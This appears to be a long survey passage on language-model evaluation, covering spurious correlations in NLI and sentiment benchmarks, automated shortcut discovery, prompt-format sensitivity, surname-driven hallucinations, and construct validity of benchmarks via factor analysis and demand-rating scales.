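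BLiMP covers only English, the native language of the linguists who wrote its templates. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) extends the method to other languages, using contrasts such as agreement on the second of two coordinated verbs, and Hu and Levy ran preliminary experiments in Mandarin. Mandarin verbs don't change with the number of the subject, so Mandarin has no counterpart to the agreement contrast in *The cats annoy Tim*, and an average over Mandarin phenomena would not measure the same thing as BLiMP's average for English.

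## Finding spurious features automatically with language models

Linguists chose the phenomena in BLiMP, and CheckList's users choose the capabilities they test. Eisenstein concluded that identifying harmful correlations takes domain knowledge, so the search for spurious features depends on people too. Researchers have begun to use language models for this work. *UNMASK* describes a procedure in which a model proposes features, writes code to detect each one, and edits examples to test whether a classifier depends on them.

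### From proposals to confirmed shortcuts

In the main experiment, GPT-4o read 5,000 training pairs from MultiNLI, without their labels, in batches of 40. It proposed up to five surface patterns per batch, 625 in all. For each pattern, it wrote a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. The code for one pattern, for example, returns true if the premise and the hypothesis have more than two words in common. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code on the examples from which GPT-4o had drawn the pattern, and GPT-4o rewrote any faulty code. Discarding duplicates and code that still failed left 172 patterns.

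The next step used the labels. A program ran the code on all 5,000 pairs and calculated each pattern's odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. It kept a pattern only if the ratio was at least 1.5 for some label and the association was statistically significant in two separate parts of the data. The z-test for competency problems has no equivalent of the 1.5 minimum. The program then ranked the remaining patterns and kept ten.

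To test whether a trained classifier used a pattern, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite examples without it. Most hand-made counterfactual edits change the label, but these had to preserve it. The Python code confirmed that the pattern was gone. Qwen3-32B then labelled the new pair without seeing the intended label, and the program rejected the edit if the two labels differed. For the accepted edits, the researchers measured

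$$\overline{\Delta p} = \text{average of } \big[\, p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x) \,\big],$$

where $x$ is the original pair, $x'$ the edited one and $p(y \mid \cdot)$ the classifier's probability for the label $y$ that goes with the pattern. They counted a classifier as dependent on the pattern if this probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The changes in probability appear to be BERT's.

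| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | BERT depends on it | RoBERTa depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
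| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. It is unclear whether BERT uses the pattern in the last row. The researchers take that row as evidence that a classifier may ignore even a strong correlation, but it includes only 27 edited pairs, and they calculate that a real effect of the observed size would reach significance only about a third of the time. The average fall was also larger than for the pattern in the row above, which reached significance.

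The other results depend on the quality of the edits. All the edited examples had the label that goes with the pattern, so the test measures a loss of confidence in the correct answer. Any edit that makes a pair harder to understand could cause such a loss, and the paper describes no comparison with equally heavy edits that leave the pattern in place. One human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half of them from a second task, and judged that 94 preserved the label, including 45 of the 50 for inference. The other five inference edits were borderline cases that had drifted towards neutral, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten made a pair neutral, and BERT rightly lowered its probability for the old label from 0.9 to 0.1, the average would fall by 8 points without any shortcut, which is as large as the reported effect for negation.

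RoBERTa's results partly answer this objection. RoBERTa received the same edits as BERT, and its predictions hardly changed for three of the contradiction patterns, so those edits can't have altered the label very often.

### Toxic comments

The second task was to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, a dataset that also records which of eight demographic identities a comment mentions. GPT-4o did not see these records. Six of its ten final patterns contain identity terms, and together they cover every identity except male and female. Both classifiers depended on all ten patterns.

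The researchers then used the Python code to sort training comments into groups by pattern and label, and retrained BERT's last layer on groups of equal size. Accuracy on the worst-classified combination of identity and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

To find out what the language model contributed, they repeated the retraining with features from simpler searches. Single words with high pointwise mutual information (PMI) gave about 65%, or 68.2% after the same statistical filtering. GPT-4o's proposals without the filtering also gave about 65%. So both the proposals and the filter seem to help, at least with this kind of retraining. With product of experts, another debiasing method, the PMI words did better than GPT-4o's features, at 69.3% against 66.0%. The editing test made little difference here. Dropping the one pattern that failed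 a stricter version of the test changed BERT's score from 70.7% to 71.8%, less than the variation between training runs.

### Which definition of "spurious" applies

The paper formally defines a feature as spurious if it changes the probability of any label, which is the more general form of the condition behind competency problems. GPT-4o received a narrower instruction, to look for patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification" and that come from how people collected or annotated the data. The editing test uses a third criterion, invariance to changes that preserve the label.

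"Not logically necessary" is a much weaker condition than a low probability of necessity in the sense of Joshi and colleagues. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction, but it isn't logically necessary for that label because many contradictions contain no negation. Similarly, "excellent" isn't logically necessary for a positive review, and hardly any word is logically necessary for any label. The further requirement that a pattern be irrelevant to the task should exclude words like "excellent", but in practice it didn't. For the IMDb film reviews, the ten patterns that GPT-4o proposed and the filter kept were all based on words of praise or criticism, such as "superb" and "worst".

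The editing test rejected these patterns. On IMDb, eight of them occurred often enough to test, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by only 0.67 points on average. On SST-2, the average change was 0.26 points for five patterns. The researchers expected this result because sentiment words are what the task measures. A simpler explanation is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment, and IMDb reviews average 231 words, so plenty of other praise or criticism remained. BERT could rely heavily on sentiment words as a class and still change its probabilities very little when a few of them are removed.

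The same test gave the opposite result for this kind of word in toxic comments. The pattern "idiot" or "stupid" produced the largest fall, 66.8 points, although an insult expresses toxicity as directly as "superb" expresses approval. Other patterns may account for part of the fall, because GPT-4o usually removed all the patterns it could from a comment at once. The result does reveal a fault in the classifier, which misses many toxic comments once the familiar words are gone, but it does not show that "idiot" is irrelevant to toxicity. Joshi and colleagues would ask whether inserting the word into a harmless comment makes the comment toxic, and the procedure does not test that.

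### When the proposing model is wrong

The method misses any shortcut that GPT-4o doesn't propose, because later steps only remove candidates. The researchers acknowledge that their format also excludes shortcuts such as topic and style, which a line of code can't detect.

The opposite error is to propose a feature that is a good reason for the label. The statistical filter cannot catch this error, because good reasons also correlate with labels. On RewardBench2, the benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, there was no trained model to test, so the filter was the final check. Its strongest finding, with an odds ratio of 161, was that people prefer an answer with a refusal phrase when the prompt concerns personal information. The benchmark should probably reward that behaviour in a set of safety questions. The same report lists the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step", which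 correlated with preferred answers to mathematical problems and is a much better candidate for a shortcut. A person with some knowledge of the benchmark could quickly tell the two apart.

The code can also be wrong. GPT-4o described one IMDb pattern as "favorite" in a negative context, but the code checks for negative context only by looking for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so "know" or "another" counts. In practice, it detects almost any review that contains "favorite", yet Qwen3-32B had approved it. In the paper's example of a successful edit, GPT-4o removed "no one" from a hypothesis and inserted "cannot". The code marked the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't on its list of negation words.

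Rediscovering word overlap and negation in MultiNLI is weak evidence that a language model can find unknown shortcuts. Papers had documented both cues years before GPT-4o, and may well have been in its training data. The same holds for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that found the same three families of cue (overlap, negation and length) when it replaced GPT-4o. RewardBench2 is a better test because it appeared in 2025, after GPT-4o. The patterns found there include the names of the school houses in *Harry Potter*, which reflect the topic of some questions. Experts are unlikely to have listed this pattern in advance.

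### A search by counting

A statistical search needs no proposals. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* ranks all two-word sequences in SNLI hypotheses by a score it calls log-frequency local mutual information:

$$\text{LF-LMI}(w, l) = \log \mathrm{count}(w, l) \cdot \log \frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

The second factor is PMI. Ordinary local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the count itself, so a very common phrase can reach the top of the ranking with only a slight skew. Taking the logarithm of the count reduces this effect. It also gives a score of zero to any phrase that occurs only once with the label, which avoids PMI's known weakness with rare words.

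The table compares three word pairs for the label "contradiction". The z-statistics, and the LF-LMI score of "in the", follow from the published counts.

| Word pair | Occurrences | P(contradiction given pair) | LMI | LF-LMI | z-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the | 33,127 | 0.42 | 3,269 | 2.2 | 33 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 0.86 | 3,097 | 7.75 | 68 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 1.00 | 1,962 | 8.26 | 60 |

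LMI ranks "in the" first, while the new score ranks "nobody is" first. Only one of LMI's top 15 pairs for contradiction contains a negation, compared with five of the new score's. The new score's other pairs include "watching tv", "at home" and "a cat". Its list for entailment includes vague phrases such as "a human" and "is outside", and its list for neutral includes added details such as "on vacation". These lists are easier to read than those from LMI, but the z-test would also have ranked "in the" below the other two pairs. The new score mainly favours phrases that nearly always occur with one label, which are good starting points for edits. It has no threshold for significance, and the paper evaluates it by inspecting the lists rather than by testing whether a classifier depends on the phrases.

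Counting word pairs finds patterns that a language model reading small batches would probably miss. "Tall human" occurs 587 times in SNLI, always in neutral hypotheses, perhaps because a few workers habitually added "tall" to make a statement uncertain. That is about one premise-hypothesis pair in 940, so a sample of 5,000 would contain around five, scattered over 125 batches. But counting word pairs in the hypothesis can't detect overlap with the premise or a difference in length, which were among the strongest patterns in MultiNLI.

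Both papers also use language models to decide the correct label of an edited pair, as Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts do for their contrast sets. The instructions must still define the labels, because the outcome depends on those definitions. For SNLI, the judging models had to treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so that any person, object or animal it doesn't mention is absent. Under this rule, a hypothesis that adds a dog is a contradiction, though a reader who asks only what could be true might call it neutral. For MultiNLI, Qwen3-32B had to answer "neutral" when the premise gives no evidence either way. On 1,350 pairs from a dataset of deliberately disputed examples, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time.

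### Features of the prompt

People usually prompt a large language model with an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples, so there is no labelled training set for the task in which to count correlations. The features that cause trouble, such as the layout of the prompt, may also be the same for every example. A feature that never varies carries no information about the label, so neither the z-test nor LF-LMI can identify it as spurious. Counterfactual invariance still applies, because one can change the layout and see whether the answers change.

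In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurement of this kind. They wrote a grammar of prompt formats, in which a format consists of field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", along with separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and field names, so changing "Answer" to "ANSWER", or a pair of vertical bars to a line break, gives an equivalent format. They define a model's spread on a task as its accuracy with the best format minus its accuracy with the worst.

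They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and kept the solved examples and their order fixed. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. A 7.5-point difference means that at least 7.5% of the answers changed, and possibly more, because some changes cancel out. Larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread. For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

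Such differences can reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison fair. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of results over several formats. They tested models from 2023 and earlier, and newer models may be much less sensitive to format.

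Format is an easy case because everyone agrees that a line break should not change the answer to a question. Wording is harder because, if a tester replaces one word in an instruction with a near-synonym, someone has to judge whether the task is still the same. Sclar and colleagues left paraphrases out of their grammar to ensure that equivalent formats had the same meaning. One could interpret the effect of fuller instructions in the dispute over grammaticality judgements as a failure of invariance, or as a sign that the shorter question was unclear.

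A model can also be too insensitive to wording. Its answers may be stable only because it ignores a definition in its prompt, as the models that Chance and Chang tested on slurs largely did. Testers must therefore decide which changes of wording should affect the answer. Demir and colleagues had to make the same choice for pairs of prompts about different people.

### Surnames and made-up answers

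Large language models also pick up correlations from the text on which they are trained, and these can affect answers to questions of fact. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied this with invented people, so that they could set the strength of a correlation themselves. They generated 20,000 profiles with six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise the value was random. If there are $k$ possible values, a guess based on the surname alone is right with probability

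$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k},$$

which is just over 0.9 when $\rho = 0.9$.

The researchers trained small networks similar to GPT-2 on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, then asked the networks for the birthplaces of people in the training set and of non-existent people created by changing a middle name. A hallucination detector has to distinguish the two kinds of answer using either the model's uncertainty or its internal representations. When $\rho$ is zero, the surname doesn't help predict the city, so the model is uncertain about an unknown person's birthplace and a detector can use that uncertainty to identify the made-up answer. When $\rho$ is high, the model confidently names the city associated with the surname. The detectors became much less accurate as $\rho$ rose, and the same happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

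A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose that in some region of the input space the label is +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, so its average is 0.98. A model that generalizes well will output about 0.98 for a new input there. If the detector accepts every answer with confidence above some threshold lower than 0.98, it will also accept this one. A model that only memorized its training examples would be easy to check, but it would have learned nothing applicable to new cases.

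When $\rho = 0.9$, a guess based on the surname would be right about nine times in ten for a new person from the same population. The model's confidence is therefore not unreasonable as a prediction, and the correlation isn't spurious in the sense of failing to generalize. Relying on it is objectionable because the question is about a particular person, and the model presents what is usual for the surname as a fact about someone on whom it has no other information.

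Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people. As $\rho$ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions correctly about people they had seen. Most of the lost correct answers became refusals rather than false statements, so the models had become worse at telling known from unknown people in both directions. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. In a further experiment, the phrasing of a question correlated with the attribute it asked about. Detection and refusal deteriorated in the same way, which shows that training can turn wording that carries no relevant meaning into a misleading cue.

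The evidence for large models is less direct. The researchers gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Outsiders can't count correlations in GPT-5's training text, so the researchers used Wikipedia as a substitute and measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same articles. For example, when asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which shares far more articles with the phrase "computer scientist" than the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

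Models expressed more confidence, and repeated the same answer more consistently, when this overlap was high. This alone doesn't indicate a spurious correlation, because a correct answer also tends to appear in the same articles as the subject of the question. The detector results are stronger evidence. On the two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the detectors separated right from wrong answers less well as the overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. But the researchers did not control the overlap the way they controlled the surnames, so the questions in that group may have been harder for detectors for other reasons.

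## Whether the tested abilities are separate and validly measured

A test labelled "negation" measures how well a model handles negation only if the model needs that ability to pass and doesn't fail for some other reason. Psychologists call this property construct validity. A construct is a trait or ability that nobody can observe directly, such as openness to experience, so researchers have to infer it from test results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to benchmarks. A benchmark has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure.

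A spurious cue lowers construct validity because it lets a model pass without the ability, and an unrelated difficulty lowers it because it makes a model with the ability fail. Suppose a test of negation uses the format of natural language inference, with three labels. Let $a$ be the share of items on which a model understands the negation, $c$ the probability that it finds the right label on the other items anyway, and $f$ the probability that an unrelated fault spoils an answer. If the three are independent, the expected score is

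$$(1 - f)\,\big[\,a + (1 - a)\,c\,\big].$$

The three invented models below all score 72%.

| Model | Understands the negation ($a$) | Right label otherwise ($c$) | Spoiled answers ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when it doesn't understand | 58% | 33% | 0% |
| Exploits a cue in the hypothesis | 15% | 67% | 0% |
| Often answers in the wrong format | 94% | 33% | 25% |

Gururangan and colleagues' classifier scored 67% on SNLI without seeing the premise. That score accurately describes performance on SNLI, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of inference. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) make this distinction for machine learning in general, separating a dataset and its scoring rule from the abstract task that the dataset represents. Faults within the dataset, such as copies of training examples in the test set, threaten what they call internal validity.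 External validity concerns whether progress on the dataset carries over to the task.

One way to check construct validity is to compare scores on different tests. Scores on two negation tests should correlate across models, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of something else, such as subject-verb agreement. This is discriminant validity, and without it there is little reason to treat handling negation as a separate ability.

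### Inferring abilities from correlations

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation:

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ lists one model's scores on all the tests, $f$ lists its levels on the factors, and $e$ is whatever affects only a single test. The matrix $L$ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor.

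For example, suppose that four tests have these correlations across a large number of models (the numbers are invented):

| | Agreement 2 | Negation 1 | Negation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement 1 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Agreement 2 | | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Negation 1 | | | 0.63 |

If a single factor explained all four tests, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings. The product of the two correlations within the pairs (0.72 × 0.63) would then equal the product of two correlations across them (0.24 × 0.17), because each would be the product of all four loadings. The actual products are 0.45 and 0.04, so one factor is not enough. Two factors that correlate at 0.3 reproduce the table, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 for the agreement tests and 0.9 and 0.7 for the negation tests. The two agreement tests then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the first agreement test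 correlates with the first negation test at 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.24.

The calculation does not show what the second factor is. If a model could pass both negation tests with the same shortcut, models that had learned it would do well on both tests and the others would do badly on both. The correlations could be exactly the same, but the factor would measure the shortcut. Factor analysis can therefore show that two tests measure something in common without showing that it is the intended ability.

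### Three factors in 29 models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 29 models and 27 tests from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. The models had from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters. The average correlation between two tests was 0.56. Three factors, which Burnell and colleagues named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance in the scores. The table shows the loadings of some tests on these factors.

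| Test | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (questions about a Wikipedia passage) | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.84 | −0.02 | −0.33 |
| The Pile (predicting the next word) | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| BLiMP (grammatical minimal pairs) | 0.03 | 0.80 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
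| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA (true answers and common falsehoods) | −0.15 | −0.06 | 1.03 |

BLiMP, a test of grammar, groups with next-word prediction and has almost no loading on the comprehension factor. Among these models, a high grammar score was therefore a poor predictor of how well a model would answer questions on a text. This is evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things, but the test method may explain part of the difference. The four tests with the highest loadings on the language modelling factor all use the probabilities a model assigns to text, whereas many of the others require it to answer a prompt. Hu and Levy found that these two methods can give different results even for the same grammatical contrast.

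Other loadings do not fit the factors' names well. Burnell, a cognitive scientist, had classified CivilComments as a test of comprehension and TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge, but both load almost entirely on the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA requires a model to reason instead of repeating a stored falsehood. But Namjoo and colleagues found that surface properties identify many of its correct answers, so TruthfulQA may load on this factor because better models are also better at picking up such cues.

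Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). These correlations do not establish that the training damages a model's grammar. Of these eight models, the two largest from OpenAI scored above average on language modelling, while OpenAI's three smaller ones had the lowest scores of all 29 models. Most of the tests behind the language modelling factor also reward close prediction of ordinary text, which is no longer the aim once a model is trained to answer requests.

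### Models as a population

A factor analysis with three factors and 27 tests has about 105 free parameters, which is a lot to estimate from 29 models. Burnell and colleagues report a poor fit, which they had expected from such a small sample. Their analysis scored 0.70 on a common fit index, where the usual minimum is 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis produced the same three factors, although the loading of the IMDb reviews fell from 0.84 to 0.33. This analysis used the same 29 models, so it doesn't independently confirm the first.

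The models are not independent of each other either. OpenAI and Cohere built 17 of the 29, and some are different sizes or later versions of the same model. If one developer's training data helped with two unrelated tests, the scores on those tests would correlate across the whole sample. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than any human population.

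The factors also depend on which tests go into the analysis. BLiMP counted as one score, so the analysis could not have found separate abilities for agreement and island effects. None of the 27 tests was specifically about negation. The analysis therefore can't show whether the abilities listed in CheckList are separate.

Other tests and models can give quite different results. Kearns describes a 2024 study of 591 models in which Ilić and Gignac expected to find factors like those in human intelligence research, including one for reading and writing. That structure did not fit the data. They found one general factor common to all the tests, and a second that combined reading and writing with specialized knowledge.

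Kearns suspects that such general factors mostly reflect model size. If two tests each correlate at 0.7 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.49 with each other. He examined this using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set that ranges from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, he then fitted a curve that predicts scores from the number of parameters. The average correlation between the parts of the scores that the curves left unexplained was 0.48.

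So size explains part of the overlap, but not most of it. In Ilić and Gignac's study, too, size accounted for only a quarter of the variance in the general factor. Parameter count is a crude measure of how much training a model has had, so differences in training may explain some of the rest. The task format may also contribute, because all 19 tasks were multiple-choice. The software took the letter with the highest probability as the answer, so a model that was bad at matching answers to letters would have done badly on all of them.

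Kearns proposes a model in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its scores. He reports that this approach removes the dominant general factor and predicts scores on unseen tasks better than earlier methods. The unseen tasks also came from BIG-Bench Hard and had the same format, so this result does not show that the abilities carry over to a different kind of test.

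### Rating what each item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid the problem of populations by starting from the test items. They wrote 18 scales for rating an item's demands. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, including verbal comprehension and verbal expression, and five concern knowledge. The other two rate how long a person would need and how unusual the item is. A nineteenth measure gives the chance that a guess is wrong. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a written description and three examples for every level.

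The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on the scales. They ran 15 models on the items and estimated each model's ability on each scale. For verbal comprehension at level 3, for instance, they took the items at that level on which no other demand exceeded 3, and calculated the share that the model got right. They fitted a curve to these shares across the levels and defined the model's ability as the level at which the curve predicts success half the time. Adding many hard items would lower a model's average score but leave this estimate roughly unchanged, and the results of other models don't affect it.

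Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each model to predict its success on single items from the 19 ratings. They compared it with a classifier that used word vectors and with a Llama model they trained on the full text of the questions. The table gives each method's AUC for telling successes from failures (0.5 for guessing), averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

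| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Full text (Llama) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings' advantage grows as the items become less familiar, which suggests that the other two classifiers relied partly on features specific to a benchmark, much as NLI models relied on "cat". The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also close to the observed success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. On these benchmarks, predictions were less accurate for models trained to reason at length, with an AUC of 0.710 for OpenAI's o1 compared with 0.826 for GPT-4o.

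Good prediction doesn't show that the 18 abilities are separate. According to Zhou and colleagues, six of the scales alone predict success about as well as the full set. A scale for verbal comprehension could also help predict failure because long, complicated texts tend to come with hard questions.

### A language model as the rater

The method depends on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated 900 items, with three people rating each item, and settled larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect, with 0.87 for verbal comprehension and 0.94 for verbal expression. Before the discussion, the researchers' agreement with each other averaged 0.83.

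This index measures how close the ratings are, not whether they rise and fall together. If GPT-4o had rated every item 2 and the people had rated every item 3, the index would still be at least 0.83. The paper calls the same figures correlations in one passage, which would be stronger evidence, but its methods section describes only the index. The human raters also helped develop the method, so their agreement does not show that outsiders would read the scales the same way.

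GPT-4o, the rater, was also one of the 15 tested models, and its successes on familiar tasks were the easiest to predict. Its ratings might partly reflect which tasks are hard for GPT-4o in particular. The effect can't be large, because Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable. *Scales++* (2025) reuses most of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks, again with GPT-4o as the rater.

A more serious problem for language abilities is that the levels are based on how hard items are for people. Under the rule behind the scales, about three people in a thousand could solve an item at level 3. Nearly everyone can answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", so the question should rate very low on verbal comprehension. But Yoon and colleagues found that current models often get such questions wrong. The unusualness rating might help predict these errors, but the comprehension rating would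 not.

The ratings also describe how an item is meant to be solved. A person may need to compare two sentences to label an item whose hypothesis contains "nobody", while a model that has learned that this word predicts the label needs only the word. The measure of guessing is supposed to cover obvious cues, but a rater who sees one item at a time cannot notice that a word predicts the label across a dataset.

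Comparing the ratings with a benchmark's stated purpose can still expose problems. A test of one ability should include items at many levels of that ability and require little of any other. Zhou and colleagues found that several tests of reasoning about time in texts and dialogues had only a narrow range of difficulty. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable use of nearly every other ability, including verbal comprehension. Few items in any of the benchmarks required much verbal expression, so together they provide little evidence of how well models write.

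### How benchmark papers support their claims

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark creators try to establish validity. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, for titles and abstracts that mention both benchmarks and language models. Screening by GPT-4o mini and by people left 445 papers, and 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
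|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Chooses at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reports statistical tests or uncertainty | 16.0% |

The definitions concerned something whose meaning is disputed or unclear in 47.8% of cases. Many benchmarks also took their items from data that was easy to obtain, 12.3% entirely and a further 27.0% in part. These items can carry over any artifacts in the original data. The ability had several components in 61.2% of the papers, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring these separately.

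Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, whose creators say that its problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A wrong answer could come from a failure in either skill or from faulty arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill a problem needs and, more generally, testing the secondary skills separately. Yoon and colleagues did something similar for negation by counting only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation.

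The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524, which on a yes/no question would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It records only what papers report, and whether a paper argues for its benchmark's validity doesn't establish whether the benchmark is valid.

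### Evidence from inside the model

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that even a careful test measures only a model's answers, and two models can give the same answers for different reasons. They point out that researchers found the shortcuts in NLI datasets by trial and error, changing the inputs and watching the scores. If researchers could trace how a trained model reaches its answers, they might detect such a shortcut directly, even on items where the shortcut happens to give the right label.

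Lee and colleagues don't think current methods are reliable enough for this. In one case they cite, a component found using chat-formatted text seemed to control a chatbot's refusals, but the finding did not generalize to ordinary web text. They also describe how a spurious correlation can mislead someone interpreting a model. Suppose every doctor in a translation system's training data is male and every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the system choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would produce correct grammar. Examples from that data can't distinguish the two, so the person interpreting the model needs sentences about female doctors or male nurses.
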